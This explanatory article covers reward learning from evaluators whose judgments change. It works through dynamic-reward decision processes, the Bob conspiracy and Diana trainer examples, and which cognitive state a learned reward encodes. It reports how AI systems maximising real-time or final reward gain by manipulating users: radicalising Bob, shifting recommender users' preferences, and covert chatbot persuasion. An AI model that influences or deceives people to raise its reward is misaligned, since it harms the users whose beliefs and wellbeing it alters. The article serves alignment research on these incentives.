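# Reward learning from people whose evaluations change: which cognitive state the learned reward encodes

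## Reward learning and the changing evaluator

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It is useful when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer, but nobody can write down a formula for it. A person, called the evaluator, gives feedback on what the system did. A program then fits a function, the reward model, to that feedback so that it gives high scores to the things the evaluator liked. The system is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, which can score far more attempts than any person could read. The evaluator may or may not be the person the finished system serves.

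Most versions of the method fit one fixed reward model, but people's evaluations change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might also learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, though her earlier self might be horrified. A reward learned from Alice therefore reflects her evaluations in a particular state, and which state that is depends largely on how developers collect the feedback.

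### From feedback to a trained policy

The modern method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error for a numerical reward. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a human to judge all of it costs too much. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward function to people's preferences between samples of behaviour and trained the system on that function's predictions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours for which nobody quite knew how to write a reward by hand. Jan Leike and colleagues built a research programme on the same idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They liked that it separates a system's aim from its current behaviour. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning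 from human feedback, or RLHF, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that rely on it.

In the first stage the evaluator typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Turning picks into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains it, every item has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers item A to item B depends on the gap between the two scores:

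P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The items can also be stretches of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot moving. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes how, in that setting, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, refit the reward model and train again.

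The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can establish how much higher one response scores than another, but not where zero lies. This is harmless with one evaluator in one frame of mind, but causes difficulty when someone wants to add up scores that a person gave in two different frames of mind.

The second stage trains the policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions, to maximize the reward assigned by the reward model. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the initial policy.

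Feedback can come from users as well as from paid annotators who compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "love" reactions that users of a deployed chatbot attached to its replies. The model estimates the probability that a reply will earn such a reaction, and the developers trained the chatbot on that estimate alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The evaluator here is the user, who reacts during the conversation, whereas an annotator reading a transcript has no stake in it and may never have used the system before.

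The Bradley–Terry formula has a place for each response and none for the person judging, let alone for how that person feels today. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward an answer for sounding confident when it is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the missing place. They write r(x, y | s) for the score that an evaluator in state s gives to response y to prompt x, which turns the formula into

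P_s(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

They worry in particular that annotators under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they have no direct measurements of people ranking chatbot responses.

The broader claim, that one person's evaluations change, has stronger support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of work on it. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two describe the same outcome. How much these effects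 change any given set of preference labels is less certain. The effect is probably tiny for a quick factual question, but a tiny effect would be surprising over months of conversation with a therapy chatbot.

Even so, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that most pipelines still fit a single reward model to pooled data, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that rely on one snapshot of a person's preferences. Researchers have long tried to model human error when they infer rewards from behaviour, but the studies of this kind that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews assume that the person's pattern of behaviour, including their errors, stays the same throughout.

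### A decision problem in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. An MDP is written (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of situations, which the literature calls states, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the score for that step. For a chatbot, the situation might be the conversation so far and the action its next reply. The best policy has the highest expected total of R over H steps, where H is the horizon.

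The reward function in an MDP is part of the furniture, like the scoring rules of a game. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, replaces it with a whole family of reward functions and lets the person move among them. It is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of situations, as before.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′, given the current situation, the current cognitive state and the AI's action.
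- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step, with one such function for every θ in Θ.

The transition function now covers changes to both the conversation and the person, and a single reply can change both. A policy trained in this setting can exploit changes in the person as readily as changes in the conversation. Two cognitive states may score the same step differently, and the tuple does not include a rule for choosing between the scores. The evaluating state is the cognitive state whose reward function scores a step. It may differ from the person's state when the step happens. For example, on Monday Alice can hold a firm opinion about what her assistant should do on Friday, even if she expects to want something else by then.

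An MDP can include the person's cognitive state in its own state and use one reward function that takes it as an input, without extra machinery. Carroll and colleagues argue that this does not settle whose evaluation counts. If the person begins a step in θ and ends it in θ′, somebody still has to decide which of the two determines the reward. Using the state at the start of the step is a substantive choice, even if it seems the obvious reading. It also leaves no room for the objections that people who are not being manipulated can and do make to a future in which they would be happily manipulated.

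They also prove that any DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP once someone has chosen how to score whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of situations, cognitive states and actions in an interaction. The reduction includes the entire history in the state and gives the score as the reward at the end. The problem therefore has a static form, but reaching it requires first settling the original difficulty, which is how to score a trajectory when the person's evaluations change along it.

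### What a cognitive state contains

Carroll and colleagues avoid saying that a person's preferences change, because reward learning picks up more than preferences. A method that learns from clicks on clickbait may infer that people want clickbait, and one that learns from a weak chess player's moves may infer that the player is trying to lose. These errors arise because most of these methods assume that people know the relevant facts and choose better options more often than worse ones, with mistakes becoming rarer as the gap between the options widens. Anything that violates this assumption, such as a false belief, a craving or a bad mood, becomes part of the learned reward.

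They therefore define R_θ as the output of the best available reward-learning method when it is used on a person in cognitive state θ to learn how that person would evaluate every possible step. The cognitive state is then everything inside the person that affects those evaluations.

Oddly, this means that what counts as a change of reward depends on how good the method is. If a method could filter out tiredness perfectly, a person would have the same reward function whether tired or rested. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They agree that someone who refuses a second breakfast has hardly changed their values, and that a mere change of belief should not generally count as a change of reward. But a developer can set such factors aside only after separating them from preferences, which current methods mostly do not do. Even if a method did track beliefs separately, someone would still have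 to decide whether to score a reply by the user's beliefs or by correct ones, and scoring by the user's beliefs would let a system gain by deceiving the user.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's changing evaluations hide one true reward function that developers could learn as what the person really wants, given that philosophers still disagree about what is good for someone whose values change over a lifetime. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a related doubt by challenging the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

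The argument about access is more important, and it holds even if a true reward function exists. There seem to be two ways to learn that function. One is to infer it from people's biased and inconsistent feedback, which requires an accurate model of their errors. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual candidate, but it is clearly false as a description of people. Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, showed that learning both the errors and the reward from data is impossible in general, and it has proved hard even under favourable assumptions. The other way is to put people in a condition where their feedback needs no correction. Philosophers have described someone in such a condition, the "ideal observer", who is fully informed, impartial and calm, and in Roderick Firth's version omniscient, but no annotator will ever meet this standard.

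Better methods might narrow the gap. But as long as some gap remains, the rewards developers learn will vary with the person's state at the time, even if nothing deeper in the person has changed.

### Bob

A small example from Carroll and colleagues makes the problem concrete. Bob uses an AI system that, at each step, can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content. He has two cognitive states. In the natural state he is his ordinary self, and in the influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist. Showing content makes Bob influenced for the next step, whichever state he was in before. Doing nothing returns him to natural. He starts out natural, and there is only one external situation, so nothing changes except Bob. His scores are these:

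| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Each row is a complete reward function. Natural Bob gives −100 to conspiracy content at any step, including steps at which he would by then be a conspiracy theorist and enjoying it. Influenced Bob wants the content shown even at steps where he would have gone back to his old self. Suppose the AI shows content twice and then does nothing:

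| Step | Bob's state at that step | AI's action | Score by natural Bob | Score by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | Shows content | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | Influenced | Shows content | −100 | 100 |
| 3 | Influenced | Does nothing | 10 | −100 |

After the third step, Bob is natural again. The table shows everything that happened, but there is still no single answer to how well the AI did.

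Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under the reward function of every reachable cognitive state. A state is reachable if some policy gives it a non-zero chance of occurring. Both of Bob's states are reachable, since he starts in one and a single action produces the other. If the AI shows the content at k of H steps, natural Bob's total reward is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which is highest when the AI never shows the content (k = 0). Influenced Bob's total is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which is highest when the AI shows it at every step (k = H). No policy can do both at any horizon, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

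Changing evaluations alone would not have produced this ambiguity. If influenced Bob gave 20 to doing nothing and 5 to conspiracy content, his scores would still differ from natural Bob's, but both would rank inaction first, so a single policy would satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the particular numbers, which they chose as plausible answers if Bob were asked, in each state, to rate every possible step. The ranking within each row of scores is easy to accept, since a man who despises conspiracy theories might well report that he would hate to see them even if he came to believe them. It is less clear that natural Bob's −100 and influenced Bob's 100 are on a common scale, but the ambiguity does not require one because each total uses only one row.

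Most readers will feel that natural Bob is the one to listen to, since influenced Bob seems to be a product of the influence in dispute. The paper's second example makes it harder to turn that intuition into a rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she does not want the nudge, but when energised she does, even for days when she is tired. Her scores are 10, −100, −100 and 100, and her states follow the AI's actions exactly as Bob's do. Any rule based only on the mathematics must therefore treat the two cases alike, yet many people who side with natural Bob will side with energised Diana.

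## How the source of feedback sets the objective

No rule based only on the mathematics can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but training a system on either person's feedback still favors one of that person's cognitive states. People give every score in the training data while in some cognitive state, and the reward model reproduces those scores. Carroll and colleagues state this formally as Claim 2 in an appendix to their paper.

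A standard reward model takes in a situation, an action and the next situation, and returns a score. It is written R̂(s, a, s′), where the hat marks a function learned from data. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under three assumptions, this function is R̂_θ(s, a, s′) for some cognitive state θ, and that the way the developers gathered feedback determines θ. A policy that maximises the sum of R̂ over H steps therefore maximises the sum of R̂_θ, even if the developers never considered cognitive states. They add that the policy should behave with new people much as it would have if the developers had modelled θ explicitly.

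### The assumptions

- Expressive situations: the situation s contains enough information to determine the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
- Shared dynamics: situations and cognitive states change in the same way for everyone.
- Coverage: training takes in a wide enough range of starting situations and cognitive states, and the learned reward is accurate enough across that range, for the policy to cope with people it has not met.

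Carroll and colleagues call these assumptions idealised. The requirement on s is easiest to satisfy when users give feedback on their own interactions. A recommender system has a long record of what each user clicked and wrote, and much of the user's cognitive state may be recoverable from it. A transcript given to a paid annotator usually contains nothing about the annotator. The assumption of shared dynamics matters because developers pool feedback from many people. If everyone in a given state reacts alike, there is no benefit in distinguishing between people in that state. Where the assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect the learned reward to blend several cognitive states in an unstructured way, so they regard a single θ as the optimistic interpretation of current practice.

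### Three ways of collecting scores

The proof is short and informal. To keep it simple, Carroll and colleagues assume the evaluator gives a number for each step. They consider three ways of collecting these numbers, but don't claim that these are the only ones.

If Bob scores each step as it happens, the label for step t comes from θ_t, his state at that step. Because the situation reveals θ_t, the model can distinguish natural Bob's scores from influenced Bob's, and a policy trained on it maximises real-time reward. A recommender system that counts clicks as reward works this way, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But Bob's step-by-step scores never include natural Bob's opinion of what the AI should do while he is influenced, and that opinion is a large part of why readers side with natural Bob.

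Bob could score the whole interaction from a single cognitive state, determined by the course of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues write this as a function f that maps a trajectory ξ to a cognitive state. If Bob rates everything at the end, f(ξ) = θ_H, the state he has reached after the last action. On their account, the model then learns final reward, and the policy can learn which final state would give the highest scores and steer Bob towards it. By the same argument, if f(ξ) = θ_0, the state Bob started in, the model learns initial reward.

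These two choices of f differ in whether the AI can affect who judges. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, had already studied that difference in a more general setting, where an agent learns its reward function while pursuing it. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if that function depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

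Final reward is riggable in much the same sense. Even if Bob's reward model is finished before the policy starts training, the AI's last action still determines which version of Bob judges the conversation. Under initial reward, the judge is fixed before the AI first acts, so the AI can't get a more lenient judge by changing Bob, though it may have other reasons to change him.

In the remaining case, all the scores come from one fixed state, whatever happens in the trajectory. For example, developers might question Bob only while he is influenced and ask him about every kind of step. The model then learns fixed-state reward for influenced Bob. The chosen state need not occur in the interaction. Fixed-state reward and initial reward agree whenever everyone starts in the chosen state, but differ if, say, some users are already conspiracy theorists when they arrive.

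Most of this proof consists of tracking which state each label came from. If a person in state θ gave a label, a function that reproduces the label reproduces the judgment that person made in θ. The claim is hard to avoid because the argument is simple and doesn't depend on what the developers intended.

### Bob over three steps

Bob's scores from the earlier table show how much depends on the source of the feedback. The AI either shows conspiracy content at all three steps or never shows it. Bob is natural at step 1 in both cases. If the AI always shows the content, he is influenced from step 2 through the end. If it never does, he stays natural throughout.

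| Whose scores count | Always shows content | Never shows content | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's state at each step (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Always |
| Bob's state at the end (final reward) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Always |
| Bob's state at the start, natural (initial reward) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Never |
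| Influenced Bob, whatever happens (fixed-state reward) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Always |

The winner in every row is also the best of the eight possible three-action sequences. The AI's options and Bob's psychology are the same in every row, so the change in the total for showing content, from −300 to 300, comes only from the source of the scores.

The final-reward and fixed-state rows both give 300 for showing content, but they differ on leaving Bob alone. Final reward uses Bob's evaluation at the end, when the AI has not influenced him, and he approves of the outcome and gives it 30. The fixed state uses the evaluation of influenced Bob, who condemns the outcome, even though Bob never enters that state if he is left alone.

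The winners in the real-time and final reward rows depend on the level of influenced Bob's scores, not just the differences between them. The proof lets the evaluator supply numbers, but most developers collect comparisons, which fix only the differences. If influenced Bob's scores were all 50 lower, so that he gave 50 to content and −150 to nothing, he would make the same choices between the two actions. But the real-time total for always showing content would fall to −100 + 50 + 50 = 0, and never showing it would win with 30. Under final reward, always showing content would still win by 150 to 30, but it would lose by 30 to 0 if the scores were 100 lower. The initial and fixed-state rows keep their winners under any such shift because each uses the scores of only one Bob.

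If Bob only compares two actions while in one state of mind, we cannot tell from his feedback which policy is better under real-time reward or under final reward. Asking him for numbers instead may not solve this. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people express different preferences depending on whether the researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

### The final state has not happened yet

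The proof has a more serious problem when the scores come from the end of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues say that the model learns R̂ under θ_H, and that its values will differ between trajectories because θ_H does. But R̂(s, a, s′) takes only one step as input. At step 1 of 3, Bob's final state depends on something the AI has not yet done. The inputs don't include that information, so two identical first steps can have different labels, and the model has to learn a value in between.

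Reading the assumption about expressive situations very literally, to rescue the proof, creates a problem. Bob at the end gives the feedback, so the situation at step 1 might have to determine Bob at the end. It would then have to include what the AI will do at step 3, which the policy is supposed to decide. Initial reward avoids this problem because Bob's starting state is in the past, and the situation only has to include a record of it.

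What the model learns in place of final reward depends on its training data. Carroll and colleagues do not work this out, so the following calculation adds to their argument. Suppose the data come from a system that had an independent 10% chance of showing content at each step, and that Bob scored every step once the conversation had ended. The model takes the step number as an input and is fitted by least squares, so it learns the average label for each action at each step.

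At steps 1 and 2 the action has no bearing on Bob's final state, because only the last action matters for that. He ends up influenced in 10% of cases and natural in 90%, and the average labels are:

- Doing nothing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1
- Showing content: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = −80

At step 3 the action determines the final state, so no averaging is needed. Doing nothing leaves Bob in his natural state and scores 10, while showing content leaves him in the influenced state and scores 100.

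A policy trained on these scores will do nothing twice and then show content, for a learned total of −1 − 1 + 100 = 98. But that conversation leaves Bob influenced, and he resents the two steps without content. Under the true final reward, the sequence scores −100 − 100 + 100 = −100, the second worst of the eight possible sequences. The best sequence, showing content at every step, scores 300 under the true final reward but −60 under the learned model.

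Giving the model Bob's current state as well would not help, because his state at step 2 provides no information about what the AI will do at step 3.

Carroll and colleagues offer something like a reply to this. They suggest that even when the system cannot observe the evaluator's state, the policy can still maximise final reward in expectation because it receives the reward signal. That would be right if Bob himself scored each new conversation during training. But a finished reward model gives an expected score averaged over the conversations in its training data, where Bob usually ended up natural. Under the new policy he always ends up influenced, so the early scores are out of date.

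Fresh data can correct this, but the correction doesn't help Bob. Suppose the developers collect a second round of conversations from the new policy, with enough random variation that content appears at the last step 90% of the time. Influenced Bob now supplies most of the labels. The early averages become −89 for doing nothing and 80 for showing content, so the next policy shows content at every step, as it would if it optimized true final reward. The switch happens once content appears at the last step in more than about 35% of the data. Testing only the first policy would therefore mislead a developer about what later rounds would produce.

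### Step scores and whole-trajectory scores

The problem affects models that score one step at a time, which are common outside language models. When people compare stretches of behaviour, developers usually fit a function r(s, a) that scores individual steps, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) explains.

In that arrangement the person judges whole stretches, which does not by itself remove the difficulty. If Bob gives only a total for each conversation in the same 10% data, conversations that end with content average 100 − 80 − 80 = −60, and those that end with nothing average 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. A least-squares model that adds up separate scores for the three steps will therefore score content below showing nothing at the last step too. The policy that scores highest under this model never shows content, and it earns 30 under true final reward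 when 300 was available. Most people would prefer this mistake to the correct answer, but the model is still wrong about what influenced Bob wants, and the developers would have avoided the harm by luck.

A model that gives one score to the whole trajectory avoids the problem. Its input includes how the conversation ended, so with enough data it can give 300 to showing content throughout and −100 to the sequence that shows it only at the end. Reward models for language models usually have this form within a single response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the standard version, which gives one score to a complete response to a prompt. Anything the response does to its reader has happened by the time the reader judges it, and the model's input includes all of the text. The problem returns if developers split the credit among individual words without regard to how the response ends, or treat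 each response as one step in a longer conversation that the user rates at the end.

Experiments indicate that reward models that score each step separately fail when the evaluator's judgment depends on information missing from the models' input. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) compares reward models on five simulated tasks. In one task, an agent moves around a map towards treasure that is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. The models were given the agent's position but not whether it had the key, and were trained on a total score for each trajectory. The model that scored each step separately, without memory, had a mean squared error of 7.76 when predicting these totals. A neural network that carries a memory from step to step, which performed best on average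 across the five tasks, had an error of 0.39.

Because a program supplied all the labels, the experiment doesn't show how real people's states build up. It does show that the error can be large even in a very simple task. Early and colleagues suggest that the hidden information could equally be a mood or another psychological feature of the evaluator, which makes their setup close to Bob's. However, their hidden state comes from earlier events. A model's memory can retain the fact that the agent picked up the key ten steps ago, but at step 1 it can't contain the action at step 3, which hasn't happened yet.

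### Putting the person into the situation

Much of the trouble comes from information missing from the reward function's input, so the natural response is to expand the state to (s, θ), where θ is the person's cognitive state. This gives a factored MDP. Someone must still choose whether to base the reward on the person's state before a step, θ_t, or after it, θ_t+1. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing θ_t is equivalent to using real-time reward and creates the same incentives to influence people.

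In Bob's case, the choice between θ_t and θ_t+1 changes what the AI should do. Suppose there is only one step, and showing Bob content changes his state from natural to influenced. If the reward depends on his state at the start of the step, showing content gets −100 and showing nothing gets 10, so the AI should leave him alone. If it depends on his state at the end, showing content gets 100 and showing nothing still gets 10, so the AI should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Both rules are well-defined functions of the enlarged situation.

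The enlarged situation also lacks information that some objectives need. After the first step, the inputs no longer include θ_0, Bob's starting cognitive state, so the function cannot express initial reward unless the situation keeps a record of it. To express final reward, the function needs information about Bob's cognitive state at the end.

### Any objective as an ordinary decision process

A single reward function can represent any of these objectives, though, if the situation it scores is large enough. Theorem 2 in Carroll and colleagues' paper shows that, for any rule U(ξ) that scores whole trajectories, there is an ordinary MDP in which a policy is optimal if and only if it is optimal for U in the DR-MDP. That MDP keeps the full history in its state and gives U(ξ) as reward only at the last step, so every trajectory has the same score in both problems. For real-time reward, U scores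 each step using Bob's cognitive state at that step and adds up the scores. For final reward, U scores every step using his cognitive state at the end.

If the AI keeps the whole history, the number of cases it must handle grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and three steps, Bob has only seven possible histories at which the AI must act, but with 30 steps he has more than a billion. Often the AI can use much less information. Carroll and colleagues point out that real-time reward needs only the current cognitive state. For Bob's final reward, it is enough to know the step number and how many times the AI has shown content, since the last action fixes his final state. Carroll and colleagues leave open which objectives in general don't require the full history.

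The reward can also be given at each step instead of only at the end. A model with the right memory can keep a running total, which Bob as he is after each step assigns to the whole conversation so far, and reward each step by the change in that total. In the sequence "nothing, nothing, content", which the step-by-step model got wrong, the running total is 10 after one step and 20 after two. When the AI shows content, Bob is influenced and rescores the entire conversation at −100, so the reward for the last step is −120. The three rewards add up to the correct −100, so training now discourages the policy from producing the sequence.

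One of the models that Early and colleagues tested calculates step rewards this way, as differences between successive predictions of the total. It predicted totals better than any other model on two of their five tasks, including the one with the key, but its step rewards were often poor. They attribute the poor step rewards to the model being trained only to predict totals.

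## Feedback from the person's current state

Real-time reward adds up the scores that the person gives in the state they are in at each step:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here ξ is the whole trajectory and θ_t is the person's state at time t. The objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. A company also ends up with this objective almost by default if it records users' reactions as they happen and trains a system to get as many good reactions as possible.

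Carroll and colleagues loosely match several kinds of system to this objective, including recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks and TAMER, a method in which a person trains an artificial agent by giving live feedback as it acts. That person is often a trainer who is only observing, so any incentive to change someone's evaluations would be an incentive to change the trainer's. A chatbot would also come close if its developers collected a rating after every reply and trained it to maximise the total over a conversation. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some early versions of Claude made users choose between two replies before they could continue. But in 2024 Carroll and colleagues knew of no common practice of adding up such ratings across turns.

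Most recommenders at that time, and most chatbots if each reply counts as one step, were closer to myopic reward. A myopic system also scores each step by the person's current state, but it picks the action with the best immediate score and ignores later steps. It can receive the same feedback as a system that plans ahead, and the two differ only in their horizon.

### When changing the person pays

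A system that maximises real-time reward can get more of it by giving Bob what he currently likes or by turning him into someone who will give higher scores later, and training reinforces whichever gets more reward.

Showing Bob conspiracy content scores −100 once and 100 at every step after that, against 10 per step for leaving him alone.

| Horizon (H) | Always shows content | Never shows content |
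|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The best policy at any horizon is one of these two, and which one is best changes at H = 3. When H is 3 or more, the optimal system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the first opportunity and keeps him one. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so under the same objective her AI trainer nudges her off the couch whenever at least three steps remain.

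Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. They measure influence against an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes their cognitive states evolve differently than they would under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition also includes influence that is a side effect of pursuing something else.

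Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite, deterministic setting with two cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new. The person starts in θ_old, moves to θ_new only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach, and can never go back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s_new be the situation just after the influencing action. The theorem requires some policy π and some positive number ε for which

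r̄(π, s_new, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_old) > ε

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never produce θ_new. In words, the best long-run average available without influence must be lower than an average available after it. If so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

Moving the person to the new state may lose a lot of reward, but that loss happens only once. Afterwards the system gains more than ε extra reward per step, so over enough steps the gain exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the AI stops influencing him. If he stayed influenced, he would easily meet its condition, with average rewards of 100 under influence and 10 without it. Even if natural Bob hated his first exposure ten times as much and scored it −1,000, influencing him would still yield more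 total reward from the thirteenth step on.

The theorem shows that the incentive exists, but not that a trained system will learn to act on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user had a preference, represented as a direction, and tended to pick items that matched it. Preferences also drifted towards whatever the user expected to find satisfying, following a model from economics. Users whose preferences pointed in certain directions chose less randomly, which made high engagement easier to achieve with them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long run and another to maximise it only at the next step. They then rescored the items users had chosen, using the preferences those users started with and the preferences they would have developed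 under random recommendations.

| Total score, by which preferences | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned about 31% more engagement than the myopic one but did worse by both of the other standards. It moved users' preferences away from where they had started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. The system in the last column also received reward for scoring well by the other two standards. It earned about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon recommender and did far better by both. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers replaced the true preferences with estimates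 inferred from users' choices.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can find the strategy when it is available, but weak evidence about how often the strategy occurs in real products. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive.

### How readily people change

Bob is also absurdly easy to influence. Suppose that each showing of the content changes natural Bob only with probability p, after which he stays influenced for as long as the content keeps coming. With H steps left, showing it once costs 110 points, since the AI gets −100 in place of 10. If it works, the AI gains 90 points at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. So an attempt pays when

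90 × p × (H − 1) > 110

With p = 1, this gives the familiar horizon of 3. With p = 1%, the AI should leave Bob alone unless at least 124 steps remain. Resistance to influence therefore lengthens the horizon needed for the incentive to appear but does not remove the incentive.

The best recent evidence on how large p is for real users suggests that quiet persuasion by a chatbot does very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The other two groups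 used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) supports the larger result. In its two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

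The subject seldom came up, which partly explains the stealth result. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the stealth group never encountered it. But adjusting for who had actually received the persuasion raised the estimate only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they moved no further. The calculation above gives each new attempt a fresh chance of success. If the effects of repeated attempts do not accumulate, a longer horizon helps the AI much less than the calculation implies.

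Users in the experiment's stealth group were also somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations on each measure. Training a system on long-term use would therefore give it some incentive to avoid stealthy persuasion. But Velez and colleagues also found that a reward model fitted to human preferences scored stealthy replies higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on approval might therefore favour stealthy persuasion, even though it barely works.

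Real-time reward could produce larger effects than these results show. The chatbot was following an instruction, and nobody rewarded it for succeeding. Its developers had also picked the opinion to change and had it argue against what each user already believed. A system trained on users' reactions could learn which users are easy to change, and in which directions. It would learn to promote basic income only if people who favoured it gave better ratings. Making someone more dependent on reassurance, or more pleased with their existing opinions, might be much easier than changing their mind about economic policy. Velez and colleagues did not test anything of that kind.

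### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Bob is safe at one or two steps, so developers might hope to prevent influence by training systems to look only a step or two ahead. Carroll and colleagues found that some researchers recommend short horizons as a protection, while others give examples where short horizons caused the influence. They reconcile these views by separating three effects of horizon length.

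First, lengthening the training horizon adds to the plans the system can learn. If it takes ten conversations to make someone dependent on a chatbot, training over single conversations can't reinforce a plan for doing it.

Horizon length also determines whether the AI gains more than it loses by influencing someone. For example, the AI can change Bob in one step, but it has to collect the benefits for a while before they outweigh the loss.

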